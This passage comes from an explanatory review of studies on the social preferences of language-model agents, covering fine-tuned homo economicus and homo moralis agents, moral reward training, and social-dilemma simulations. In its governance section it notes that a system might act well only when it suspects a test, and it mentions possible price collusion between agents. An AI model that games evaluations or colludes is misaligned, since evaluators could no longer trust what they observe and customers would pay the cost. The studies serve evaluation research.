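*Homo economicus* should choose the second strategy and *homo moralis* the first. Each agent was trained on 400 such games, each with different payoffs. The target answers included the calculation and the choice. For 80% of the examples, Lu and colleagues picked games in which other preferences, such as altruism or inequity aversion, would have led to a different strategy. This reduces the risk that several preferences fit the same answers equally well.

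### What the trained agents chose

Lu and colleagues then tested the agents on the same kind of Prisoner's Dilemma and on two games that were not in the training data, a trust game and an ultimatum game. In the trust game, one player can invest money with another, who either returns a share or keeps everything. In their ultimatum game, the proposer offers either an equal split or an unequal one. Each game had six versions with different payoffs, and each agent played each version 50 times.

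| Choice | GPT-4o | GPT-4o told to be self-interested | Trained *homo economicus* | Trained *homo moralis* | o3-mini, no extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first | 97% | 66% | 100% | 98% | 1% |
| Return cooperation | 98% | 100% | 0% | 89% | 1% |
| Return trust | 95% | 97% | 55% | 88% | 0% |
| Accept the unequal split | 92% | 95% | 56% | 49% | 100% |

*Homo economicus* should never return cooperation or trust, and should always accept the unequal split, because rejecting it earns less. Training taught the agent not to return cooperation, which a persona instruction had failed to do. But the trained agent still returned trust more than half the time, and did so more often when keeping the money earned it more (77% of the time at 90 points, 33% at 80). It always rejected an unequal split that offered it 15 points, and took 10 instead. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini came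 closer to the formula without being trained on it.

The trained *homo economicus* also cooperated first in every game. Given its stated beliefs about its partner, defecting first would have had a higher expected payoff in all six versions (original calculation). Lu and colleagues suggest that the training data led the model to cooperate, because their selection process had favoured games in which cooperating first was the best choice. For this decision, the model seems to have learned the most common answer rather than how to calculate the best one.

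The *Homo moralis* agent responded to payoffs more sensibly. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 45, while an exploiter gets 90 and its victim 10. When one copy of the agent exploits another, the two average 50, so the formula calls for exploiting a cooperator. The trained agent returned cooperation only 32% of the time in this version, but always did so in the other five.

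The agent should also have exploited cooperators in a second version, in which mutual cooperation pays 55. The agent's stated expectation was that 90% of partners would cooperate first. Given that belief, returning cooperation earns it about 16 points less on average than exploiting its expected partner, and only 5 points more against a copy of itself, and its utility function weights the two equally (original calculation). The agent had learned to switch, but not at the point its utility function requires.

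Wording also affected the results. Lu and colleagues ran a version without identity cues, the text that describes what kind of agent the model is. They regard the differences as small, but *homo economicus* returned trust only 9% of the time without the cues, compared with 55% with them.

### The fitted parameters

Lu and colleagues summarised the choices by fitting a utility function with three parameters: envy (α), guilt (β) and the weight κ on acting as one would want everyone to act. Envy and guilt have the same meaning as in inequity aversion.

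| Agent | Envy α | Guilt β | Weight κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| *Homo economicus*, specified | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Homo economicus*, after training | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| *Homo moralis*, specified | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| *Homo moralis*, after training | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Training moved the *homo moralis* agent's κ most of the way to the specified value but removed less than a third of GPT-4o's guilt. The *homo economicus* agent lost more guilt than the *homo moralis* agent did, but its κ moved away from the specified value. Lu and colleagues note that κ is hard to estimate when an agent expects its partner to behave much as it does, because the two parts of the formula then have nearly the same value.

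The parameters also don't capture inconsistencies between games. A guilt weight of 0.22 cannot explain why the same agent never returns cooperation, often returns trust and chooses 10 points over 15. The fitted noise, which measures how loosely choices follow the fitted utility, rose from 1.8 before training to 4.5 for *homo economicus* and 2.4 for *homo moralis*.

### Cars and prices

Lu and colleagues also tested the agents on situations very different from the training games. In one, each agent rated from 0 to 100 its willingness to buy a self-driving car that sacrifices its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. *Homo economicus* gave a rating of 87.5 when the other passenger was a coworker, but 20 when it was a family member. Lu and colleagues interpret the drop as self-interest. But the agent would die in either case, and its formula gives no weight to relatives, so it should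 prefer a car that protects its passengers in both. Instead, it rated its willingness to buy a passenger-protecting car at about 1 at most.

In the pricing test, two agents ran competing firms for 300 rounds. The competitive price, at which neither firm gains by changing its price alone, was 1.47, and the price that maximised their joint profit was 1.93. One prompt emphasised long-run profit, while the other encouraged exploration and pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds of each run.

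| Agent | Rival | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| *Homo economicus* | *Homo economicus* | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| *Homo moralis* | *Homo moralis* | 1.64 | 1.44 |
| *Homo moralis* | *Homo economicus* | 1.68 | 1.49 |
| *Homo economicus* | *Homo moralis* | 1.66 | 1.48 |

The utility function of *homo moralis* implies that it should charge high prices, although Lu and colleagues regard its low prices as consistent with its Kantian preference. If both firms charge the same price, each earns most at 1.93, and the customers' losses don't count because the customers are not players. In a single round against a copy of itself, an agent with a κ of 0.5 should charge about 1.71 (original calculation). At 1.44, a firm would earn more by raising its price alone and more still if both firms raised theirs, so a higher price would increase both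 parts of the utility function.

The low prices are good for customers, but they come from a gap between the agents' behaviour and the specified preference. Faithful *homo moralis* agents would tend to collude. Perhaps the training examples strengthened GPT-4o's general idea of how a moral agent behaves more than they taught it the formula, although nobody has tested this. With only about three runs per pairing, chance could also partly explain why prices fell slightly below the competitive level, as could the prompt's encouragement to explore.

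### Rewarding a language model for keeping a rule

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, by rewarding its moves in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma rather than by showing it examples of right answers. They used utilitarian and deontological rewards much like those they had given to simple learners. For comparison, they also used a selfish reward equal to the model's own points in the game.

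Tennant and colleagues also tested whether moral training could undo a selfish strategy. They first rewarded the model for its own points, then switched to a moral reward from episode 500, and report that it could unlearn the selfish strategy. The later reward changed how the model played, but a model that gave up defecting could have acquired a concern for its partner or just a new habit of cooperating.

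The tests on four other matrix games help to distinguish these explanations. Tennant and colleagues found that certain moral strategies carried over from the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the utilitarian model also cooperated where doing so lowered the players' total payoff. A model that had learned to maximise the total would have defected there, so this one seems to have learned to cooperate. A model that had learned either rule would have behaved the same way in the Prisoner's Dilemma used for training.

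Changing the payoffs is a less useful test of the deontological rule, because the rule depends only on what the players do. A model that obeys it should refuse to exploit a cooperator whatever the payoffs are. Pairing the model with a partner that defects would be a better test, because the rule then permits either move, whereas a model that had only learned a habit of cooperating would keep cooperating.

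Tennant and colleagues also gave the moves new labels. The model still applied what it had learned, so it had not simply memorised a rewarded word. But its behaviour changed when they swapped the meanings of the labels used in training, which a test with only new labels would not have revealed. This change suggests that the model had attached some meaning to the old labels themselves.

### Moral dilemmas outside games

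An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, rewarded a language model for its answers to written dilemmas. In one, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but soon will, and the model must choose between killing him and refusing to. Utilitarianism favours killing him, while deontology and virtue ethics favour refusing. The dilemmas came from an existing set of 680 on which human annotators had disagreed about the better action. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, labelled the action each moral framework favours, so the training target was Claude's application of the framework.

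An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the frameworks disagreed, using 119 for training and 50 for testing. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, for each framework. An answer gained 3 points for choosing the favoured action, lost 1 for choosing the other action and lost 3 if the choice was unclear. It also gained 0.3 points for each keyword associated with the framework, up to a maximum of 2 points. Because training directly rewarded this vocabulary, the models' explanations are weak evidence of a moral preference. Their choices are better evidence, since the keyword bonus was too small to make up for choosing the wrong action.

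The main result is an alignment score. For each framework $f$, An and Du first compute $s_f$, roughly the share of dilemmas in which the model picks the action that $f$ favours. They then convert the shares into scores that add up to 1:

$$\text{score}_f = \frac{e^{s_f/\tau}}{\sum_g e^{s_g/\tau}}.$$

The sum runs over all three frameworks, and the temperature τ controls how much the formula exaggerates differences between them.

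| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarianism | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontology | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

The scores show a large shift towards utilitarian answers relative to the others, but not how reliably the model gives them. A score of 0.964 does not mean that the model made the utilitarian choice 96.4% of the time. An and Du do not give the value of τ. If it were 0.1, a model that chose the utilitarian action in 70% of dilemmas and the deontological one in 28% would have the same ratio of utilitarian to deontological scores as the trained model (original calculation).

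The reported results are also somewhat optimistic, because An and Du measured the score on the test dilemmas throughout training and reported the best result for each framework. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then got worse. The model trained on virtue ethics never exceeded its starting score.

None of the test dilemmas appeared in training, so the model cannot have memorised their answers, but it could have learned a shortcut, such as always picking the second option. Over all 680 dilemmas, deontology favours the first option 74.7% of the time and utilitarianism 58.5%. This difference must come entirely from the 171 dilemmas on which the frameworks disagree, where deontology favours the first option at least 64% of the time and utilitarianism at most 36%. If the test dilemmas have the same imbalance and τ is about 0.145, the shortcut would give a utilitarian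 score of about 0.96 (original calculations).

This doesn't show that the utilitarian model used such a shortcut. Position alone cannot explain the deontological result, because a model that always picked the first option would score lowest on utilitarianism, not on virtue ethics. An and Du could check for a position shortcut by swapping the order of the options, but they report no such test. Another test would change the stakes within a dilemma, for example by varying how many people the wounded soldier is likely to kill. A utilitarian model should change its answer at some point, while a model that has learned to prefer the more drastic action would not.

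### Estimating preferences before deployment

The same games could help an outside evaluator who has no control over how a company trained its model. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose estimating an AI system's preferences from controlled games before it makes consequential decisions. Their process has six stages: select games relevant to the intended use, measure the system's preferences, generate training examples from a chosen utility function, train the system on them, test it in other settings, and certify it.

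Evaluators would choose a game to suit the concern. A repeated pricing game would test whether a system colludes, a trust game whether it returns money entrusted to it, and a common-pool game whether it overuses a shared resource. Evaluators would vary the payoffs, roles and wording, then compare the system's parameters with those of people. They would need only controlled access to the system, not its code or training data. Chen and colleagues compare this to a bank stress test, in which regulators check whether the bank survives bad scenarios without examining every belief its managers hold.

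The method makes disagreements about values more concrete, because a regulator could ask how much a system will give up to avoid being ahead of others instead of debating whether it is "fair". It can also expose behaviour that looks good only on average. For example, GPT-4o cooperated at nearly the same rate whatever the payoffs, which its average cooperation rate alone would not have shown.

A company might train its system to recognise famous games and play them fairly. Chen and colleagues answer that evaluators can combine payoffs and cover stories in a huge number of ways, and that fair play that ignores the payoffs is suspicious. They would treat deliberate test detection as the law treats devices that cheat on car emissions tests. These safeguards should catch a crude rule such as "always cooperate", but a more capable system might respond sensibly to payoffs whenever it suspects a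 test and behave differently otherwise.

The estimates are not very stable. Chen and colleagues give GPT-4o an envy weight of 0.18, close to the human value of 0.16, and a κ indistinguishable from zero. Lu and colleagues, in the February 2026 version of the study that the proposal draws on, give an envy weight of 0.04 and a small but significant κ. A regulator would conclude that GPT-4o is about as envious as people or much less envious, depending on which estimates it used.

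Chen and colleagues accept that a fitted profile is useful only if it predicts behaviour in new settings. As evidence of transfer, they report that training GPT-4o on *homo moralis* raised its score on a test of resistance to harmful requests from 0.22 to 0.84. But the utility function makes no prediction about such requests, so the improvement cannot confirm it. Pricing is a fairer test because the function does predict prices, and the *homo moralis* model set prices below the competitive level when its fitted κ of 0.41 implied prices above it.

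Chen and colleagues would limit a certificate to a particular model version, system prompt, set of tools and area of use, and would require new tests if any of these changed. Their list does not include the other agents the system will interact with. Under the undercutting prompt, *homo moralis* charged less than the competitive price against a copy of itself and slightly above that price against *homo economicus*. A certificate for a pricing agent would therefore also need to specify which rivals the agent was tested against.

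## Groups of language models given no social preference

Developers train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but this training doesn't specify how much a model should give up for another player or how a group should divide its rewards. Some researchers therefore put models in social dilemmas without giving them a persona or fine-tuning them on a social preference, to see how they behave by default. These experiments can't reveal a behaviour gap, because there is no specified preference to compare the models' choices with. They do show the behaviour a designer starts with when adding a preference later.

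### The same dilemmas with a moral story

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoralSim, a set of repeated two-player games in which the profitable move is usually unethical. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, two firms sell a cleaner that they market as environmentally safe, and each can secretly switch to a cheaper, harmful formula. With 88 customers buying, each firm gets 44 if neither switches. If only one switches, it gets 66 and its rival gets 22. If both switch, the resulting scandal shrinks the market and each gets 30.

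In the second story, rival AI companies choose whether to train on private emails and chats. In the third, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. A neutral version has no moral story. The prompts give the agent no explicit goal, and its opponent either always cooperates or always defects. In half of the set-ups, an agent that earns less than 20 in a month goes bankrupt. Under this rule, a safe firm facing a harmful one goes bankrupt in any month with fewer than 80 customers, whereas the harmful formula would have earned it 30 (original calculation).

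The table shows how often nine models cooperated, averaged over the games, opponents and survival conditions.

| Model | No moral story | Moral story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
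| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

A moral story made all nine models more cooperative, but they still varied widely in how much they cooperated. All of them cooperated less when they could go bankrupt. Most models cooperated most with a business partner under contract and least when failing to cooperate would violate users' privacy. Backmann and colleagues point out that the players are partners in the contract story and competitors in the other two, so the models may have responded to that relationship rather than to who gets hurt.

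The opponent's actions were the best predictor of whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated, but the contract story and the type of game mattered more for GPT-4o. Rewording the prompts shifted the scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by an average of only 1.8 percentage points in the two set-ups tested.

In MoralSim's second game, each player decides how much of a required sum to pay into a fund that the two then split equally. Backmann and colleagues call it a public goods game, but in the moral stories the fund does not grow. If one player pays in 93 and the other pays nothing, each gets 46.5 back. Paying in only moves money to the other player and leaves the players' total unchanged, so an agent that cared only about that total would have no reason to pay.

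Yet all the models cooperated more in this game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation does raise the total reward. Their cooperation therefore looks more like a habit of keeping contracts and meeting stated obligations than concern for the players' joint reward. Backmann and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the difference. In this game, players can pay part of the sum rather than all or nothing, and the Prisoner's Dilemma prompt lists the unethical move as an option, which may make it seem acceptable.

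### Sharing a resource that can run out

MoralSim builds on GovSim, a simulation by Piatti, Jin and colleagues (*Cooperate or Collapse*, 2024) in which agents draw on a shared resource. Five agents, each running its own copy of the same model, try to harvest as much as they can without exhausting the stock (*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025). *Cooperate or Collapse* reports that only the most powerful models ever sustained the resource, and that even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Communication between the agents was key to sustaining it.

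A group can exhaust its resource because its members are greedy or because they misjudge how much is safe to take. Piatti and colleagues tested universalization, the moral idea of asking what would happen if everyone did the same, by telling agents how much each could take before the resource would shrink if everybody took that amount. This information could correct a misjudgment, even though the experiment seems at first to address greed. For example, if a lake holds 100 fish and the fish left at the end of a month double in number, five agents can take 10 each without reducing the stock, and they would be told this limit.

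The agents managed the resource significantly better when the prompt included a sentence about what would happen if everyone acted alike. *Homo moralis* preferences involve the same consideration, but the improvement doesn't show that the agents acquired such preferences. The sentence also includes the result of a calculation, which would help agents that already wanted to preserve the stock. A fairer test of the moral idea would compare this sentence with a prompt that gives the safe amount and leaves out what everyone else might do.

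### Contributing to a public good

In a third simulation, SanctSim, agents contribute to a common pool instead of taking from one. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute. The program multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally, so in a group of seven, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

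Before contributing, agents chose between two groups with separate pools. In one group, members could spend tokens from a second allowance of 20 to reward or punish each other. A reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost 1 and took 3 from its target. If all seven agents contribute everything and nobody punishes, each earns 52 tokens a round. If nobody contributes or punishes, each earns 40. The prompts included the rules but no goal.

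The table gives averages per round. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The last five rows are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Tokens contributed | Free riders | Tokens earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
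| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. o1-mini's written reasons included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, although nobody had asked it to maximise that payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the game's settings and retold it as a story for o1-mini and Llama 3.3, and the difference between the two models largely remained.

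Contributions alone are a poor guide to how well a group did. GPT-4o-mini contributed more than GPT-4o but earned almost 7 tokens less per round. The high-effort version of o3-mini would have earned about 47.5 tokens from its contributions if nobody had punished anyone (original calculation). It actually earned 37.0, less than a group earns when nobody contributes or punishes. The group lost more to punishment than it gained from cooperation, as happened with the fines in Harvest.

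People in the experiment that SanctSim copies gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. All the models gave more rewards than punishments, and GPT-4o hardly punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that models may not understand deterrence. But GPT-4o's agents also had little to punish, because their groups had no free riders.

### Altruists and egoists in a simulated city

Larger groups make it harder for an agent to see how its choice affects everyone else. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, placed 225 agents in a city of nine blocks with room for 50 residents each. A resident's satisfaction depends on the share $\rho$ of places in its block that are taken:

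$$f(\rho) = \begin{cases} 2\rho & \text{if } \rho \leq 0.5 \\ 1.5 - \rho & \text{if } \rho > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

Everyone is fully satisfied, with a score of 1, when each block is half full. But a block that is slightly too full is better for its residents than one that is slightly too empty. A resident of a block with 30 people scores 0.90. If it moves to a block with 20 people, its score drops to 0.84, but its old and new neighbours gain 1.38 between them (original calculation). A resident that cares about the total score therefore moves, while a selfish one stays.

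Li and colleagues ran each model with and without a public message board, where residents could post anonymous messages and like each other's posts. They counted a move as altruistic if it raised the city's total satisfaction without benefiting the resident that made it.

| Model | Share of best total, no board | Share of best total, board | Altruistic moves, no board | Altruistic moves, board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
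| o1-mini | 86% | 93% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini | 86% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 94% | 0% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% | 100% | 31.2% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 51.9% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53.8% | 63.6% |

They call the first three models "Adaptive Egoists", meaning that they put themselves first but become more altruistic under social influence, and the last three "Altruistic Optimizers". The label "adaptive" does not fit o3-mini, which made no altruistic moves with or without the board. The board raised o1-mini's total, and its most popular message urged residents to keep densities balanced by staying where they were. But o1-mini reached 94% without a board or any altruistic moves when a different version of the prompt asked residents to consider how their moves would affect others' decisions, so a better total does not prove greater altruism.

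The 86% arises when residents abandon two of the nine blocks and spread evenly over the other seven, which gives each a score of about 0.857. Nobody has a selfish reason to move to an empty block, because the first person there scores only 0.04. Even a resident that weighted everyone equally would stay, since moving alone would lower the total score by about 0.2 (original calculations). As in the cost-sharing games, a group can be stuck in a bad equilibrium that altruism alone would not undo. The altruistic models probably avoided it by moving into underfilled blocks before those emptied.

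Li and colleagues quote an agent running on DeepSeek-R1 that gave up 0.02 of its own satisfaction to raise the city's total by 1.40. An agent would do this if it valued each other resident's satisfaction at 1.5% of its own. An o1-mini agent gained 0.02 while lowering the total by 1.44, so it must have valued the others' satisfaction at less than 1.5% of its own (original calculations). These examples distinguish slight concern for others from almost none. Testing whether the "altruists" would make a real sacrifice requires moves that lower their own satisfaction more.

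The prompt may also have encouraged concern for the group. It defined a "collective reward", and the main version included a request that residents consider this reward as well as their own. In a simpler version without that request, about half of the moves by Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were still altruistic, so the request can't fully explain their altruism. The board's instructions included a sample message about what might be "better for everyone", which makes it harder to attribute the change in o1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B to norms that the agents developed themselves.

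### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

SanctSim suggests that reasoning models cooperate less than other models, and MoralSim's results are consistent with this. With a moral story, the three reasoning models in MoralSim cooperated 23% of the time on average, and the other six cooperated 50% of the time (original calculation). However, o3-mini cooperated more than two of the models without reasoning. The two DeepSeek models are a closer comparison because they come from the same developer, and the reasoning model, R1, cooperated only about 7 percentage points less than V3.

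Two other results count against a general rule that reasoning makes models less cooperative. In SanctSim, raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its average contribution from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, although the high setting was run only once. In the simulated city, two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made the largest shares of altruistic moves.

Reasoning may make a model better at pursuing whatever goal the prompt mentions. SanctSim's prompt explains how to calculate an agent's own payoff, and o1-mini maximised that. The city's prompt also describes a collective reward, and DeepSeek-R1 gave up a little of its own reward for it. This would also fit Lu and colleagues' finding that, without training, o3-mini behaved almost exactly like a payoff maximiser. Adding a line about the group's total to SanctSim's prompt and removing the description of the collective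 reward from the city's would test the idea, but neither study did this.

None of these experiments included a model released in 2026, so they don't show whether newer reasoning models still contribute less. Yadav and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, but told them to be greedy or selfless, so the results don't measure the models' default behavior.

### Dividing goods between other people

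An agent that plays for itself may keep more because it is selfish or because it interprets the task as a competition. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, mostly avoid this ambiguity by having the model divide goods among other people. They asked four models for the fairest division in ten problems from an earlier experiment with human participants, repeating each problem 100 times. In one problem, the model divides three goods and 5 units of money among three people who value the goods differently.

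| Recipient | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| B | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| C | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If A gets the first good, B the second and C the third, their shares are worth 45, 40 and 45 to them. If B also gets the money, all three end up with 45, but C would still rather have A's share. Giving the money to C instead would remove that envy but leave B with 40. Among people, 55% chose the equal division. GPT-4o chose it in 8% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never proposed it.

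Across the ten problems, people most often chose a perfectly equal division, even when it wasted something. The models more often proposed divisions in which nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off, or in which nobody envied anybody else, even when this meant large inequalities. A designer who asked such a model to be "fair" and meant "equal" would leave a specification gap, because the model would apply a different meaning of the word.

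The models' choices changed when Hosseini and Khanna let them pick from a menu of four or five divisions. GPT-4o then chose the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually chose it too. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 almost never did. When the models had to construct a division themselves, they tended to hand out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, and they made errors comparing values. This procedure rarely produces equal shares, so the first result partly reflects the models' limited ability to work out a division, not just their preferences. When the models were told to care about equality, even GPT-4o found an equal division only about 17% of the time.

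### Unfair treatment that spreads

The default tendencies of a group can also change while it is running. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation framework called ProSim and uses it to connect 104 agents in a social network. Each agent rated on a seven-point scale how willing it would be to help in six situations, such as volunteering, donating and recycling. Agents running GPT-4o averaged 4.13, close to the average of 4.23 among 104 human participants, and the agents and humans agreed closely on which situations deserved more help.

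The prompts gave these agents personality traits, including a level of altruism, so the agents are not a pure baseline. But the traits stayed fixed when Zhou and colleagues introduced unfair policies, so they cannot explain why the agents then became less willing to help. When some agents got recognition for helping and others got none for the same effort, willingness to help fell by 25–32% in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. When the same task placed a heavier burden on some agents than on others, willingness fell by 19–23%.

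In a run with GPT-4o, Zhou and colleagues imposed unequal burdens on 20% of the agents. In each of 30 rounds, a random tenth of the network's links became active, and agents saw their linked neighbours' decisions before again rating their own willingness to help. By the tenth round, most agents reported more unfairness, including many that had not suffered any, and willingness to help fell throughout the network.

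Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to perceived unfairness, since the agents that perceived the most unfairness were the least willing to help. But an agent that copies less helpful neighbours would also become less willing, and could then describe its situation as unfair. A useful control would be to make 20% of agents unhelpful for a reason unrelated to fairness and check whether the decline spreads as far. The agents also only stated their willingness, without giving anything up, so the percentages may not carry over to games in which helping requires a sacrifice.

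In another test, agents watched one player divide $30 with a second player and could pay to wipe out the first player's share. GPT-4o reliably punished very unequal divisions, more often than people did, though it had hardly punished anyone in SanctSim. DeepSeek-V3 punished unfairness almost regardless of the cost, while Qwen2.5 rarely punished at all. A model's failure to punish in one game is therefore weak evidence about how it will respond to unfairness in another.

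## Experiments with people who design or instruct agents

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the formula or wrote the instruction and also decided what it was supposed to mean. Other designers may have only a rough idea of how much an agent should care about others, and the program they write may not match it. Some experimenters have therefore studied the people who build or instruct agents.

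### Students and the programs they wrote

Zuckerman, Cheng and Nau (2018), in *Modeling agent's preferences by its designer's social value orientation*, compared the social value orientation of 28 students with that of programs they had written. The students took the ring measure, a psychological test with 24 choices between two divisions of points. In one, a student could take 26 points and give another person 97, or take 38 and give 92. The total points a student took and gave determine an angle. Twenty-one students were cooperative (between 22.5° and 67.5°) and seven were individualistic (between −22.5° and 22.5°).

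The programs competed in the life game. In each round, the computer draws four numbers between 0 and 9 and uses them as the payoffs of a two-player, two-move game. One round may be a Prisoner's Dilemma, the next a Stag Hunt, and another no dilemma at all. The programs get the four numbers as input before they move, but not the total number of rounds.

A program written for this game can't fill in a questionnaire, so Zuckerman and colleagues turned the questions into rounds of the game. Each player receives the "self" amount from its own choice and the "other" amount from its partner's. In the example, two players who both take the first option get 26 + 97 = 123 points each. Switching to the second option always raises a player's own score by 12 and lowers its partner's by 5, so the player doesn't need to guess what its partner will do. The researchers rescaled the payoffs, let each program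 play some rounds against a partner that moved at random, and calculated an angle from its choices in the test games.

The correlation between the students' angles and their programs' angles was 0.4 in the first round, rose to about 0.55 for several rounds, then fell and levelled off. Zuckerman and colleagues call this correlation "medium–high". It was about 0.6 among the roughly 12 programs that used only the current payoffs. Among the other 16, which adapted to their partner's past moves, it varied between −0.4 and 0.4. With only 16 programs, none of those values differs reliably from zero (original calculation).

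### What the correlation leaves unexplained

A correlation of 0.4 means that differences between designers account for 16% of the variation between programs, and a correlation of 0.55 means they account for 30%. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval around the 0.4 correlation is wide, from about 0.03 to 0.67 (original calculations).

Even a perfect correlation would not show that the programs shared their designers' values. If every program were 30° more selfish than its author, the correlation would still be 1. Most programs in a larger set of 71 from the same kinds of classes were individualistic, while most of the 28 students were cooperative, so the programs may have been generally more selfish than their authors. However, the two samples differ, and the 28 students were volunteers.

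The students also had a reason to write selfish programs, since their grade depended partly on their program's total points. A cooperative student who wrote a selfish program may have written exactly the program they intended. The correlation could then reflect beliefs instead of values, if cooperative students expected their classmates' programs to cooperate and thought that cooperating would earn more points. A better test of the specification gap would ask students to write a program that plays as they would, then compare each student's angle with their program's.

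Some programs' designers specified a wish to beat each partner rather than to earn a high total. These programs chose the first move only if it would put them ahead of a partner who chose the second. Suppose two players get 9 each if both choose the first move and nothing if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the first move earns 3 and the second earns 4. These programs would choose the second move because 3 is less than 4, although the first earns more whatever the partner does (original example).

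### Programming a car in advance

People may also give a machine different values from the ones they act on themselves. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, found that people programmed autonomous vehicles to cooperate more in a social dilemma than they did when they made the driving decisions themselves. Gratch explains in the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* that the researchers had expected the opposite, because earlier work suggested that people become more selfish when they act through human representatives.

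De Melo and colleagues attribute the result to salience. Someone programming a car beforehand notices the immediate gain from a selfish move less than a driver does, and thinks more about the wider consequences. They also found that past experience affected how people programmed the machines, so the same person might specify a different preference after a few bad encounters.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) also reports that groups cooperated more, and succeeded more often, when participants delegated to an artificial agent. They played a public-goods game in which the whole group faced a shared risk. The effect was weaker in groups that mixed people and agents. Salience could explain this too, but so could commitment, since participants who delegate to an agent that follows its program can't give in to temptation partway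 through the game. Participants also wrongly believed that artificial agents would contribute less, so some may have tried to make up for an expected shortfall.

The car has a specification gap if the choice the person makes at the wheel represents their values, because the program is then too generous. But if the choice they make after thinking ahead represents their values, the program may express those values better than their own driving does.

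### Rules, examples and a dial

Delegation had the opposite effect in experiments on honesty. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants saw ten die rolls and earned 1 cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reports paid 35 cents and reporting ten sixes paid 60. Participants either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do so. The table combines two experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, and a later experiment in which 390 people wrote instructions in their own words.

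| Who reported, and how | What participants did | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Machine, rules | Stated what to report for each of the six outcomes | About 75% |
| Machine, plain language | Wrote an instruction and classified it themselves | About 75% |
| Machine, training examples | Picked an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest data set | About 50% |
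| Machine, goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People were less honest with the examples and the dial than with the rules. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Writing "if the roll is 1, report 6" makes the lie hard to ignore, while turning a dial towards profit produces the same lie without anyone having to state it.

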